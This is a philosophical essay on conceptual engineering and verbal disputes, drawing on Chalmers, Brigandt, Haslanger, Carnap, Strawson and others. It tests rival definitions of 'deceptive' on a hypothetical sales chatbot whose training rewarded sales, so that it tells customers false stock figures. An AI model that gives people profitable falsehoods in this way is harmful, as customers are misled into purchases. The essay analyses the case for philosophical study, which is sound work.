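Andy Clark and David Chalmers applied similar reasoning to "belief", a word that doesn't stand for a substance. In their 1998 article "The Extended Mind", Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook guides Otto's actions the way memory guides Inga's, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as she did before she thought about it.

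Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, recalls that they could have introduced a new word, "e-believe", that covers both Otto and Inga. They would then have claimed only that e-belief forms a unified category and plays the most important roles people associate with belief. Instead they claimed that Otto literally has the belief, because they thought "belief" already refers to whatever plays those roles.

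That last step depends on whether "belief" has been the English name for e-belief all along. Someone could agree that e-belief is the better category for explaining why people go where they go, and still think that people use "belief" only for something in a person's head. Chalmers also argues that keeping the old word encourages people to use the broader category in their explanations. But that practical reason would hold even if "belief" had never covered notebook entries, so it isn't evidence that the word did.

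It also matters which roles are most important. If the aim is to explain why Otto walks to 53rd Street, there is good reason to group him and his notebook with Inga and her memory. A psychologist who wants to explain how memories fade, and how new ones interfere with old ones, has less reason to do so, because the ink in Otto's notebook doesn't fade when he writes something similar on the next page. Chalmers doesn't mind if people would rather argue about the categories than the word "belief", and he thinks the claims about e-belief are the ones that matter.

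### Classical and molecular genes

Scientists' purposes can also change what a word applies to. Brigandt (2013), in *A Critique of David Chalmers’ and Frank Jackson’s Account of Concepts*, argues that this happened to "gene". Geneticists in the 1920s knew that genes were associated with chromosomes but not what they were made of. They identified genes by their effects. Broadly, they counted a difference in some region of a chromosome as a difference between genes if it produced a difference in a trait. This let them predict how traits would be distributed among offspring.

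From the 1960s, molecular biologists wanted instead to explain how a gene gives rise to its product inside a cell. A cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, then uses the RNA sequence to assemble a protein. To explain this, they needed to define genes by their structure, as stretches of DNA that code for a product.

The two definitions can give different counts. Studies in the 1970s suggested that a region called the achaete-scute complex contained five genes, which geneticists had distinguished by their effects on traits. In the 1980s, molecular biologists found four genes there that were responsible for all those effects. The counts differed because the molecular biologists were counting a different kind of thing, not simply because they had corrected a mistake.

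In the 1970s, molecular biologists could define a gene as a stretch of DNA with recognizable start and end points that codes for one protein. This definition no longer settled what counts as one gene once they learned that cells often cut up the RNA copy and join selected pieces, so a single stretch of DNA can yield several proteins. A biologist can call that stretch one gene with several products or several overlapping genes. Cells also sometimes make a single protein by joining RNA from separate stretches of DNA, sometimes on different chromosomes. A biologist can call each stretch a gene, although none of them codes for a protein by itself, or treat them all as parts of one scattered gene. Which answer is more useful depends partly on whether the biologist is studying RNA or proteins.

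Brigandt explains these changes by adding a third component to a scientific term's meaning, alongside its extension and intension. He calls it the term's epistemic goal, the kind of knowledge that a community of researchers uses the term to obtain. For the molecular gene concept, the goal is to explain how genes produce their molecular products. A new definition is a rational improvement if it serves the goal better than the old one. When the goal stays the same, researchers haven't changed the subject, even if the new definition covers different stretches of DNA.

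This is also why Brigandt thinks Jackson and Chalmers give too much weight to what an individual speaker could say about imagined cases. A geneticist in 1925 couldn't have imagined a cell that splices RNA, because she lacked the concepts. Even if she had formed a view about how to count genes in such a cell, her colleagues could reasonably have overruled her. Jackson and Chalmers could answer that a complete description would include enough detail to teach her those concepts. But Brigandt thinks learning them would give her good reason to change her concept of a gene. If she did, her answers would no longer show what she had meant before.

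Brigandt's proposal explains why it was reasonable to redefine "gene", but it doesn't show that the new definition was true of the word all along. If the extension changed, a geneticist who counted five genes by their effects was right about what she was counting. The goal also changed between classical and molecular genetics, and Brigandt has to defend that transition separately. When biologists in different fields used "homology" for different purposes, it gradually split into what he thinks are now three concepts.

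### Changing what a concept covers

Sally Haslanger uses a similar idea to defend changes in the meanings of social terms. *How Not to Change the Subject* (Haslanger, 2019) starts from an externalist view of concepts. On her account, a concept's content is a division of all possible things into those it covers and those it doesn't. Having the concept means being able to track that division and respond to it. A vet and a child can both have the concept of a dog, although the vet can answer many more questions about dogs.

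Haslanger calls improving a concept "amelioration" and distinguishes two kinds. In epistemic amelioration, people come to understand better what the concept already covers. They might learn that poverty takes different forms at different ages. A new definition of poverty that reports what they have learned can be true of the word as people used it before. In semantic amelioration, people change what the concept covers, so the new definition isn't true of earlier use.

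She then has to explain why a concept with new content isn't a new concept. She answers that concepts, besides standing for their content, organize people's questions and responses and help people coordinate. A concept can therefore survive a change of content if it keeps its place in that activity. Her example is the metre, whose length scientists have set at least six times since 1798, using different devices and sometimes changing it slightly. It would be strange to say that each change gave people a new concept, since they wanted a stable unit of length throughout.

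Haslanger's main social example is marriage. She supposes that the concept once covered only couples of different sexes, and that it had a place in a social system that managed intimacy, households and the care of children. Same-sex couples were already doing some of the same things before the law recognized their marriages. If people then changed the concept to include them, she would call it the same concept, because it had the same place in that system. She doesn't insist that the concept changed, since people might instead have misunderstood all along what marriage was.

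The philosopher Herman Cappelen objects that words have no functions that could settle such questions. The word "salmon" lets people talk about salmon, but beyond that they use it for countless purposes. Haslanger replies that something can have a function relative to a system we want to explain. Bees are pollinators in a system that grows fruit and producers in one that makes honey. Both are facts about bees, although people choose which system to study. The reply works, but someone who appeals to the function of "marriage" or "deception" must then first say which system she has in mind, and other people may have good reasons to choose a different one.

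### Later agreement and earlier meaning

Derek Ball goes further than Brigandt or Haslanger. In a chapter of Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), he argues that a definition can conflict with what nearly everyone now says and still be true of the word as they use it. He begins with how people argue about such definitions. For example, an opponent of same-sex marriage might say that the purpose of marriage is to produce children, and a supporter might reply that elderly couples can marry.

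Ball assumes that we should interpret people in an apparently sensible debate as saying things that they have reason to believe and that bear on the dispute. If the supporter has given "marriage" a new meaning, the opponent's statement doesn't fit this assumption. In the old sense, it might be true but would be irrelevant to whether people should adopt the new one. In the new sense, it would be obviously false. The supporter should therefore be able to ignore it, but she feels that it threatens her view and gives a counterexample. Ball concludes that they are using the word with the same meaning.

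According to Ball, the meaning they share fits the supporter's definition because people can partly fix what a word means by accepting a sentence that contains it. If someone declares that "this rod is one metre long" is true, she fixes the meaning of "metre" without changing the length of the rod. On Kripke's theory, people can go on using such a word correctly without knowing about the original declaration. Ball thinks that the declaration can also come after people have started using the word. If everyone comes to accept, for good reasons, that two men can marry, their agreement helps to fix what "marry" meant throughout the debate. A former opponent who says "I used to think that two women couldn't marry, but I was wrong" is then telling the truth.

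Ball prefers the views people hold at the end of a debate because by then they have considered more evidence. That is a good reason to trust their judgment, but it isn't clear that their judgment also determines what they meant earlier. Unlike a past declaration, which can affect how later speakers learn and use a word, a future agreement can't have affected the people who used the word before it. The supporter and her opponent might instead share a meaning because, for example, both want to talk about whatever role marriage plays in society.

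### What would have to be true of "deceptive"

Suppose a customer says that a sales chatbot deceived her, then learns that nothing in the program represented what was actually in stock. She might take it back and say the chatbot was just wrong. Or she might say that it still deceived her, because she bought something she didn't need. A definition of "deceptive" can count as a discovery only if people like her are willing to let an explanation of the clear cases correct what they say about the others. One explanation of the clear cases must also be better than its rivals.

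"Deceptive" probably doesn't refer to a single mechanism in the brain, since a visitor from another planet could deceive people without having it. But it might refer to a role, as Clark and Chalmers think "belief" does. The functional definition describes one such role. Fireflies that lure more prey tend to leave more offspring, and the chatbot's training reinforced replies that led to sales. In both cases, false beliefs that benefit the sender help explain why the messages persist. The same explanation applies to many swindlers, who keep deceiving people because they profit from it.

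It doesn't explain how a sender will behave when the incentives change. If the shop starts paying for accurate answers, the assistant can immediately say "forty" because he knows the figure. The chatbot can't do that until somebody retrains it or gives it access to the stock records. Anyone who wants to explain this difference has reason to prefer the intentional definition, which separates the two.

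So the two definitions explain different things, and it isn't obvious which matters more. Brigandt's examples suggest that researchers might keep using one word and rely on context to show which sense they mean, as molecular biologists do with "gene", or that the word might split, as "homology" did. In either case, both evaluators could be right about the chatbot within their own research, but neither could claim to have discovered the one thing that "deception" stood for.

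People also often use "deceptive" to warn others or to blame someone, and explaining things isn't its main use. Warning others about a sender is useful whatever he knew, but whether to blame him usually depends on what he knew and intended. Brigandt accepts that some concepts serve ethical or political goals, and he doesn't claim that every scientific concept has an epistemic goal. If "deceptive" has several purposes with no order of importance, appealing to its purpose can't show which definition is true.

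### Whether any useful redefinition becomes a discovery

One worry is that this view makes it too easy to present a new definition as a discovery about what a word already meant. A regulator who finds it convenient to count every false message as deception could say that the word has always served to protect customers, and that her definition is what people meant all along because it protects them better. Jackson's imaginary philosopher could defend his stipulated definition of free action in the same way.

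Ball answers that a stipulation does change the subject if people treat it as settling the matter and refuse to hear arguments against it. If I decide to call tails "legs", I can't refute someone who says horses have four legs, because I am no longer talking about the same thing. Philosophers who propose a definition of free action usually argue for it, and Ball thinks they can be right about free action as people have always understood it. This answer covers arbitrary stipulations, but the regulator may have arguments too, and she may persuade everyone.

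A better reply draws on Eronen's account of identity statements, because a claim to have discovered something can fail in ways that a useful decision can't. Anyone who claims that deception has always been the production of profitable false beliefs needs evidence that people were already using the word for whatever explains the clear cases. They also have to show that producing such beliefs shares the other properties of deception, as Hertz did for light. Iowa's commission attempted neither with its rule about smells, and no experiment could have shown that it had misidentified what an objectionable smell is.

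The functional definition faces such a test. People generally assume that a deceiver could give the true answer if it suited him, and neither the firefly nor the sales chatbot can. Perhaps this assumption is just a false belief about deception, like the old belief that fire is a substance. But people gave up that belief because chemists had a theory that explained enough about burning. A defender of the functional definition would need to show that it explains as much about deception, including the deceivers who seem to confirm the ordinary assumption.

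This reply protects Kripke and Putnam, who think the samples and their nature settle what a word applies to, even if nobody ever finds out. Brigandt and Haslanger don't need it where they admit that the extension has changed. It helps Ball less, because he makes people's eventual agreement part of what fixes the meaning. He says his account makes no definite prediction about disputes that people never resolve, and the evaluators have not resolved theirs. The first evaluator could therefore know everything about the chatbot, the warehouse and present-day English, and still not know whether her report of deception is true.

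## The view that a better meaning may replace the ordinary one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that when biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they replaced the everyday concept with a new one because the old one was of little use to them. On his view, they didn't have to show that earlier speakers had been wrong about whales, only that the new concept worked better in biology. Biologists may instead have discovered what "fish" had meant all along.

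If Carnap's approach suits "deceptive" too, the two evaluators can stop arguing about whose definition is correct and ask whose is more useful for their work. But a customer who asks whether a chatbot is deceptive may then get an answer to a question she didn't ask. P. F. Strawson raised this kind of objection in 1963, and philosophers still debate it.

### Carnap's method

Carnap called his method explication and described it most fully in his 1950 book *Logical Foundations of Probability*. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) explains its two stages. The theorist first clarifies which concept she wants to replace. She can't define it exactly, because it isn't exact, but she can say that she means fish the animal and not the sign of the zodiac, and she can list some clear cases. She then states rules for using the new concept, in the terms of her theory. In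 Carnap's example, slightly simplified, biologists replaced *fish* with *piscis*, which applies to cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates. Whales had been clear cases of fish, but the new concept excludes them. Fishmongers could go on using the old concept, which suited their purposes.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, Carnap accepted that nobody can call such a replacement correct or incorrect, because the old concept is too inexact for a new one to capture it exactly. He instead proposed four criteria that a replacement can meet to varying degrees. Similarity means people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, although Carnap allowed considerable differences. Exactness means explicit rules determine how to use it. Fruitfulness means it lets people state many general laws, or many theorems if it belongs to logic or mathematics. Simplicity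 applies to both the definition and the laws, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between candidates that were otherwise about equally good.

His other main example was temperature. People can often feel which of two things is warmer, and physicists replaced this concept of warmth with one that they define by thermometers. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, checks the new concept against the four criteria. Something that feels warmer usually does have a higher temperature, so the two concepts are similar. Thermometers make the new concept exact and detect differences too small for anyone to feel. The new concept is fruitful because it appears in laws such as the ideal gas law, which implies that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises in proportion to its absolute temperature. Nobody could state that law in terms of how warm a gas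 feels. The rules for using a thermometer and the law are also simple.

### What the criteria ask for

Similarity is the hardest criterion to pin down. It can't always require the old and new concepts to cover the same things, as an example from W. V. Quine shows. Mathematicians often need ordered pairs, in which (3, 5) differs from (5, 3). They require only that (x, y) = (z, w) if and only if x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski defined the pair (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}, which meets this requirement. People who used ordered pairs before him weren't thinking of sets like that, but Quine didn't think this mattered, because the new concept served the purpose for which they needed the old one.

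Whether a replacement is similar enough therefore depends on who is using it and for what purpose. Brun's example is the botanical definition of a berry, which excludes strawberries and blackberries but includes bananas and aubergines. Someone who brings an aubergine to a cook who asked for a berry dessert has changed the subject, but a botanist who uses the definition to group fruits by their structure has not.

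People can also test similarity by experiment, as Jonah Schupbach did with the concept of explanatory power. He proposed that a hypothesis h explains some evidence e to the degree

[Pr(h | e) − Pr(h | ¬e)] / [Pr(h | e) + Pr(h | ¬e)],

where Pr(h | e) is the probability of h if e is true and Pr(h | ¬e) is its probability if e is false. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the explanatory power is 0.6. Pinder describes how Schupbach told participants what two urns contained and then showed them balls drawn from one of the urns, without saying which. After each draw, they rated how well each urn would explain the results so far. Their ratings were closer, on average, to Schupbach's formula than to any of the rival formulas he tested.

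Carnap said that the new concept must be more exact than the old one, but Brun points out that *piscis* might be just as vague as *fish*. *Piscis* is better for biology because its boundary is in a different place. Brun therefore requires only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old one and that its rules be free of ambiguity and contradiction.

Pinder thinks Carnap's idea of fruitfulness is too narrow because it leaves out concepts that are useful but don't appear in scientific laws. For example, the definition of "planet" that astronomers adopted in 2006 helped them classify objects in space. Pinder would call a concept fruitful if it helps the theorist achieve whatever she introduced it for. Brun would add other virtues to Carnap's list, such as explanatory power and success in predicting new phenomena, but he doubts that there are exact rules for weighing them against each other.

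### Scoring two definitions of "deceptive"

Brun holds that the best replacement depends on the theory it must serve. Suppose one research team wants to know which messages become common when training rewards sales, and another wants to know how a sender will behave when someone changes the sender's information or incentives. Each team judges how well the functional and intentional definitions of deception serve its purpose.

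| Criterion | Theory of which messages become common | Theory of how a sender responds to change |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Functional: it keeps the firefly, which biologists call deceptive | Intentional: it leaves out honest mistakes |
| Exactness | Functional: researchers can count sales and check stock | Unclear: both intention and benefit are hard to establish in a program |
| Fruitfulness | Functional: the same generalizations cover people, insects and programs | Intentional: it groups senders that can correct themselves |
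| Simplicity | Functional: it needs no account of the sender's mind | Intentional: it uses only terms that the theory already needs |

An example shows why even similarity depends on the theory. An honest shop assistant reads "two left" in a faulty stock record, tells a customer so and earns a commission when she hurries to buy. Under the functional definition this is deception, though few English speakers would call it that. The first team can accept this result, because a reward for sales would encourage the assistant's mistake just as it encourages a lie. The second team can't, because the honest assistant will give the true figure as soon as somebody corrects the record, and a liar may not.

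The functional definition also doesn't cover a lie that the customer believes but that earns the liar nothing. The first team has little reason to care about such a lie, since a reward for sales wouldn't reinforce it. The second team does have reason to care, because the same person may lie again when there is more to gain.

So the functional definition is better for one theory and the intentional definition for the other, even though the facts about the chatbot are the same. Carnap would accept this, because he expected people to replace a concept for a particular purpose and keep the old one for others. Brun reserves the word "explication" for theoretical purposes. He thinks people can redesign concepts for practical purposes in much the same way, but must judge the results by different criteria. A shop manager deciding whether to discipline the assistant, for example, may need a third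 definition.

### Strawson's objection

Strawson objected that to use Carnap's method is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it with offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. People use language to plead in court, to judge one another's characters and to describe how things look and feel, as well as to do science. Strawson thought that these everyday uses give rise to philosophical problems, and that a concept designed for the narrower purposes of science won't solve them.

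Philosophers often quote this remark as if it were the whole objection, but Pinder argues that Strawson had more in mind. Strawson was mainly concerned with puzzles in which people reason from ordinary concepts to a conclusion they can't accept. Solving such a puzzle requires finding the mistake and explaining why people didn't notice it.

Pinder illustrates this with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong. It seems to follow that the plate is neither warm nor cold, nor anything in between. If physicists replace "warm" and "cold" with "temperature", nobody can state the puzzle any more, because a thermometer can measure the plate's temperature however warm or cold the plate feels. But the physicists haven't shown what was wrong with the original argument or why it seemed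 convincing.

The sales chatbot raises a similar puzzle. Something deceived the customer about the stock. Nobody at the shop knew what the chatbot was telling people, so the chatbot must have deceived her. But the chatbot didn't know that its message was false, and nothing can deceive a person without knowing that its message is false. An evaluator who adopts the functional definition will reject this last claim immediately. That removes the puzzle from her reports, but it doesn't explain why so many people find the claim plausible. To explain that, she would have to look at how people ordinarily talk about deception. She might notice, for instance, that a message can be deceptive even if nobody set out to deceive.

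Strawson made a separate argument about replacements that stay close to the ordinary concept. He accepted that they could help and didn't accuse them of changing the subject. But he argued that a philosopher who uses one to solve an ordinary puzzle has to explain how it resembles the old concept and how it differs. That takes an accurate description of the old concept, and Strawson thought this description did most to solve the puzzle. Pinder suggests that Strawson could claim Schupbach's experiment as support, since it describes how people ordinarily judge explanations.

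Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a special instrument, the microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher answered that nobody accuses him because his problem was never about the pocketknife. Someone who wants to understand an ordinary concept is like someone who wants to know how to use the pocketknife properly, and a microtome won't help with that.

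Pinder accepts Maher's answer but thinks Carnap's reply shows that the objection applies only to people who are trying to understand the ordinary concept. An engineer who wants the chatbot to stop giving false stock figures can define "deceptive" in whatever way helps her do that, but a customer who wonders whether a program can really deceive anyone needs help understanding the ordinary concept.

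The charge of changing the subject applies only when the new concept fully replaces the old one. A theorist who keeps both can prove something about the exact concept and then ask whether the proof carries over to the ordinary one. Maher did this with the claim that a law of the form "All F are G" gains support from anything that is both F and G. He defined "confirmed" exactly and proved that the claim can be false when there is no background evidence. He then translated the proof back into ordinary terms and thought it was still a good argument.

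The example of the honest assistant shows that this method can also reveal a difference between the two concepts. Under the functional definition, he deceives his customer. That result sounds false when the evaluator translates it back into ordinary English, so she learns that the ordinary verb "deceive" requires more than a profitable falsehood. Pinder concludes that an exact concept used in this way can do more to solve a philosophical problem than Strawson allowed.

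### How a topic might outlast a meaning

Philosophers now apply Strawson's worry to redefinitions of every kind. McPherson and Plunkett report that Herman Cappelen calls this broader problem "Strawson's Challenge". If "deceptive" is redefined so that it applies to different things, a sentence containing it may seem to answer an old question about deception when it answers a new one. Several philosophers reply that people can still discuss the same topic after a word's meaning changes, but they disagree about what makes it the same topic.

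Cappelen thinks topics are less finely divided than meanings. Suppose one speaker calls Serena strong compared with other tennis players, and another calls her strong compared with other celebrities. "Strong" has a different extension in each remark, but we can truthfully report that both speakers said Serena is strong. If they said the same thing, they were talking about the same topic.

Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, responds with two definitions of torture. A United Nations document defines it as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. A US Department of Justice document requires pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or lasting damage to an important bodily function. Suppose interrogators cause a prisoner's organs to fail, and both organizations say that he was tortured.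 A journalist could report that they said the same thing. She could also insist that they didn't, since they would have contradicted each other if his organs had survived. Cappelen accepts that people can dispute judgments about whether two speakers said the same thing. Belleri thinks people can dispute them in every case, so the judgments can't show whether any particular redefinition has kept its topic.

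Amie Thomasson, Michael Prinzing, and Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp appeal to a concept's function instead. For Prinzing, this is the concept's original purpose, whether or not anyone planned it. For Simion and Kelp, it is the function the concept has acquired through its history in a system of human practices. Haslanger treats "family" much as she treats "marriage". The word now covers more kinds of household, but she thinks it expresses the same concept because it still helps people keep track of how others organize domestic life.

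Belleri objects that people can describe a function more broadly or more narrowly. Until the late twentieth century, the law and custom of Western countries organized domestic life around marriage between men and women. Someone could say that the function of "family" has changed because the word used to track domestic life within that system and now tracks it within another. Similarly, the functional definition of "deceptive" preserves the word's function if that function is to warn people about senders who profit from falsehoods, but changes it if the function is to warn people about senders who do this knowingly. Someone who appeals to function needs a reason to prefer one description other than that it gives the answer she wanted.

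Sawyer, in *Truth and Objectivity in Conceptual Engineering*, separates what a word means from the concept it expresses. A community's use of a word determines its linguistic meaning, which determines the word's extension. In many cases, contact with some real property determines the concept, and the concept determines the topic. Sawyer borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge about a patient, Alf, who thinks the arthritis in his knee has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis occurs only in joints. Alf and his doctor can disagree about arthritis because they share the concept.

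Sawyer thinks a whole community can be as wrong as Alf. In her view, it can then change a word's meaning to reflect a better theory and still be thinking about the same thing, even if the old and new extensions don't overlap. But she thinks some changes of meaning do change the topic, such as that of "meat", which once meant food in general.

Her account explains how the evaluators could define "deceptive" differently and still share a topic, but only if the word expresses a concept of a single property that people have been in contact with all along. She argues that many social properties are stable enough for this. "Deceptive" is a difficult case because adult swindlers have usually both told falsehoods knowingly and profited from them. If people have been in contact with both properties, something other than that contact has to determine which one they were thinking about.

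### Topics as ways of dividing up possibilities

Kocurek, in *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, thinks people can settle whether a redefinition changes the topic without agreeing on a theory of concepts, as long as they say exactly what is under discussion. Kocurek makes this precise with a model from the philosopher David Lewis, who treated a topic as a partition of possible worlds. A partition divides the worlds into groups, called cells, with each world in exactly one. If the topic is the weather, two worlds belong to the same cell when they have the same weather. A claim is on the topic if the worlds where it is true make up one or more whole cells. "It is raining" is therefore on the topic. "Aliens are invading" is not, because two worlds can have the same weather although aliens invade only one of them.

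Kocurek also distinguishes a conceptual tool from the role it fills. On one version, the tool is a rule for applying a word (an intension), and its role is to be that word's meaning. Suppose a committee must decide which rule "deceptive" should stand for. Two worlds belong to the same cell if the committee chooses the same rule in both. A member who proposes the functional rule is suggesting a new tool for the same role, and her proposal is on topic because it picks out a whole cell.

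Now suppose the committee wants to keep the intentional rule and is only deciding which word should express it. The rule is fixed, and the members are choosing a role for it. Someone who proposes the functional rule for "deceptive" has changed the topic, because her proposal doesn't say which word should express the intentional rule. Kocurek makes the same point with the astronomers' vote on "planet" and concludes that keeping a concept's role is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the topic. Whether the topic stays the same depends on the question people are trying to answer.

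A proposal can stay on topic and still be bad. Kocurek observes that if friends are deciding where to eat, someone who suggests the inside of an active volcano has answered the question, even though the suggestion is a bad one.

One possible objection is that this model avoids the difficult cases, since people who ask what deception is aren't usually asking a committee to choose a meaning. Kocurek replies that such questions have two readings. A child who asks "What is a planet?" while filling in a worksheet wants to know about planets in the current sense of the word. An astronomer who asks the same question at a meeting about classification may want her colleagues to decide how to use the word. A new definition can answer the astronomer's question but not the child's.

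### "Is this model deceptive?"

Suppose a shopper asks an evaluator, "Is this model deceptive?" because she wants to know whether she can rely on what the chatbot says about stock. Her question divides the possible situations into two groups, those in which the chatbot's stock figures are reliable and those in which they aren't. She isn't asking anyone to choose a meaning for "deceptive". Four situations are enough to show how the evaluators' definitions compare with her division.

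| Situation | Are the stock figures reliable? | Verdict on the functional definition | Verdict on the intentional definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The chatbot gives the true figures | Yes | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| B. It gives false figures that increase sales, and nothing in it represents the true ones | No | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| C. It gives false figures that increase sales, and it disbelieves them | No | Deceptive | Deceptive |
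| D. It repeats false figures from a faulty stock record, and they don't increase sales | No | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |

The shopper's partition has the cells {A} and {B, C, D}. The functional definition divides the situations into {A, D} and {B, C}, and the intentional definition into {A, B, D} and {C}. None of the evaluators' possible verdicts matches either of the shopper's cells, so none is on her topic in Kocurek's strict sense.

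They may still be useful to her. If either evaluator reports that the chatbot is deceptive, the shopper can conclude that its stock figures aren't reliable, because B and C both belong to the cell she is worried about. But a verdict of "not deceptive" could mislead her, because she may take it as permission to trust the chatbot whichever definition the evaluator used. On the functional definition, the chatbot could still be repeating false figures from a faulty record. On the intentional definition, it could also be giving her profitable falsehoods without knowing it.

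An engineer may instead want to know whether accurate stock records would correct the false figures. Accurate records might help in B and D but probably wouldn't in C, so she needs a definition that separates C from the other two, as the intentional definition does.

*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) argues that a redefinition can leave the original problem unsolved even if it doesn't change the subject. For example, even if Cappelen could show that the functional definition still concerns deception in his broad sense, the shopper would not know whether a chatbot that passed the evaluator's test was giving her the right figures.

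### Verbal disputes and the cost of changing the topic

Knoll (2020), in *Verbal disputes and topic continuity*, argues that no existing account of when two people share a topic removes the danger of merely verbal disputes, in which people seem to disagree about the facts but only use a word differently. She thinks these accounts make such disputes easier to overlook.

Suppose the first evaluator reports that the chatbot is deceptive, and a customer who uses the word in the intentional sense replies that it can't be, because it doesn't know what is in the warehouse. If someone assures them that they are discussing the same topic, they may keep looking for evidence to settle the matter. There may be none, because they already agree about the messages, the sales and what is inside the program. They would do better to notice that one of them has changed the meaning of the word.

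Cappelen and Sawyer could reply that people can share a topic and still check whether they mean the same thing by a word. But those people would still have to compare their definitions to find out whether their dispute is verbal, because sharing a topic doesn't settle that. Philosophical argument alone can't show how often talk of a shared topic stops people from checking, because that depends on how people behave.

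In a later paper, *Topics, disputes and ‘going meta’* (2021), Knoll defends the simple view that people who redefine a word replace one meaning with another. Sawyer and Ball both reject this view, partly because people on either side of a proposed redefinition seem to disagree about the thing itself. Knoll replies that they may be "going meta", or arguing about the word. For example, people who seem to be arguing about whether a chatbot deceives may instead be arguing about how to use "deceive". That can be a real disagreement, with reasons on both sides, even if each side means something different by the word.

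Even if redefining a term often changes the topic, people can still decide that the change is worth making. Knoll thinks that those who redesign concepts should mainly aim to change topics for the better and accept the risk of verbal disputes. McPherson and Plunkett treat keeping the same topic as one consideration among several, and they think its importance depends on the context. For example, a new definition might be justified despite changing the topic if it removes a contradiction or an injustice, but people may also misunderstand or resent it.

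Belleri suggests that people decide at the start of an inquiry whether the meanings of its main terms may change. In what she calls a semantically conservative inquiry, those meanings must stay the same, and someone who changes one has failed to answer the original question. In a semantically progressive inquiry, people expect some meanings to change, so a new definition doesn't disrupt the work.

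The evaluators could agree to work in this second way. If they chose the intentional definition because it helped them predict how programs behave, the change of topic would cause them little trouble, since everyone involved would know about it. But a shopper who sees "not deceptive" on the shop's website hasn't agreed to that definition. She may rush to buy something because the chatbot tells her there are only two left, so the evaluators would have to warn her that their verdict doesn't mean the figure is true.

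## The view that the disputed word should be set aside

An evaluator who has to warn shoppers that "not deceptive" doesn't mean "accurate" could leave the word "deceptive" out of her report. She could write instead that the chatbot tells customers two units are left when the warehouse holds forty, and that its training rewarded sales. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, recommends something like this for most arguments about what a thing is. He accepts that a disputed word may have a definite ordinary meaning, but he thinks people can usually find out what they wanted to know about the world without settling that meaning.

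### Disputes that are only about a word

He begins with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, so that the trunk always stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, then behind it, then on its left. Once people draw this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

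Chalmers thinks a dispute can be about a word even when both people mean the same thing by it. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false without believing it was false, and they agree on how much she was to blame. One says she didn't lie. The other says she did, because he thinks "lie" covers any false statement, but he changes his mind after thinking harder about lying. He may have had the same concept of lying as the other speaker all along and been wrong about what it required. If so, the two contradicted each other, and his claim that she lied was false. But their dispute was still about a word, since they agreed about everything Sue had said and believed.

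Chalmers therefore counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means, even when one side is right about the meaning. Suppose the intentional definition of the English word "deceive" is correct. The evaluator who uses the functional definition would then be wrong, as Jackson would say, to report that the chatbot deceives customers. But she and her colleague would still agree about the chatbot, and correcting her English wouldn't teach her anything new about it.

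Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, doubts that verbal disputes always arise from speakers' beliefs about meaning, since speakers may not have any. Young children, for example, use many words well before they can think about what words mean. He prefers a looser test, which Chalmers also considers, of whether reasonable people would agree about the claim if they agreed about the word's meaning.

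### Barring the word

Chalmers applies this idea through what he calls the method of elimination. People stop using the disputed word and its undisputed synonyms, then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, a sentence is part of the dispute if agreeing that it is true would lead them to accept the original claim, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to reject it. If they find such a sentence, and their disagreement about it isn't also verbal, they have something to investigate. If they find none, the original dispute was wholly verbal, unless it was about certain very basic words.

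In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers says that people will agree about whether Pluto is a planet once they agree on what "planet" means. By contrast, people who agree on the meaning of "killed" may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy, and they can continue without using the word by arguing about who fired the shots. Astronomers who stop using "planet" might still disagree about whether scientific usefulness should decide how they use their terms. Chalmers doesn't count this as part of the dispute about Pluto, because it bears on whether Pluto is a planet only through the question of what "planet" should mean.

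Suppose the two evaluators agree not to use "deceive", "mislead" or "trick" when they discuss the sales chatbot. They already agree about the messages, the stock, the sales and the lack of evidence that anything in the program represents the true figure. Without those words, they can't find a sentence about the chatbot that one accepts and the other rejects, so their dispute is verbal.

Two engineers who both use the intentional definition could have a factual dispute about whether the chatbot deceives customers. One expects a search of the program's internal activity to show that it disbelieves its own message, and the other expects the search to find nothing. If they came to agree about what the search would show, they would also agree about whether the chatbot deceives customers. The evaluators' dispute about the same question is verbal, which is why Chalmers applies "verbal" only to disputes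 between particular people, never to questions themselves.

### Deception-1 and deception-2

When people disagree about a definition, Chalmers suggests a special version of the method, the subscript gambit, in which they bar the word and give each definition its own label. Here, deception-1 is whatever fits the functional definition, and deception-2 is whatever fits the intentional one. Both evaluators accept that the chatbot commits deception-1 and that there is no evidence it commits deception-2. They then ask whether they still disagree about anything involving these labels.

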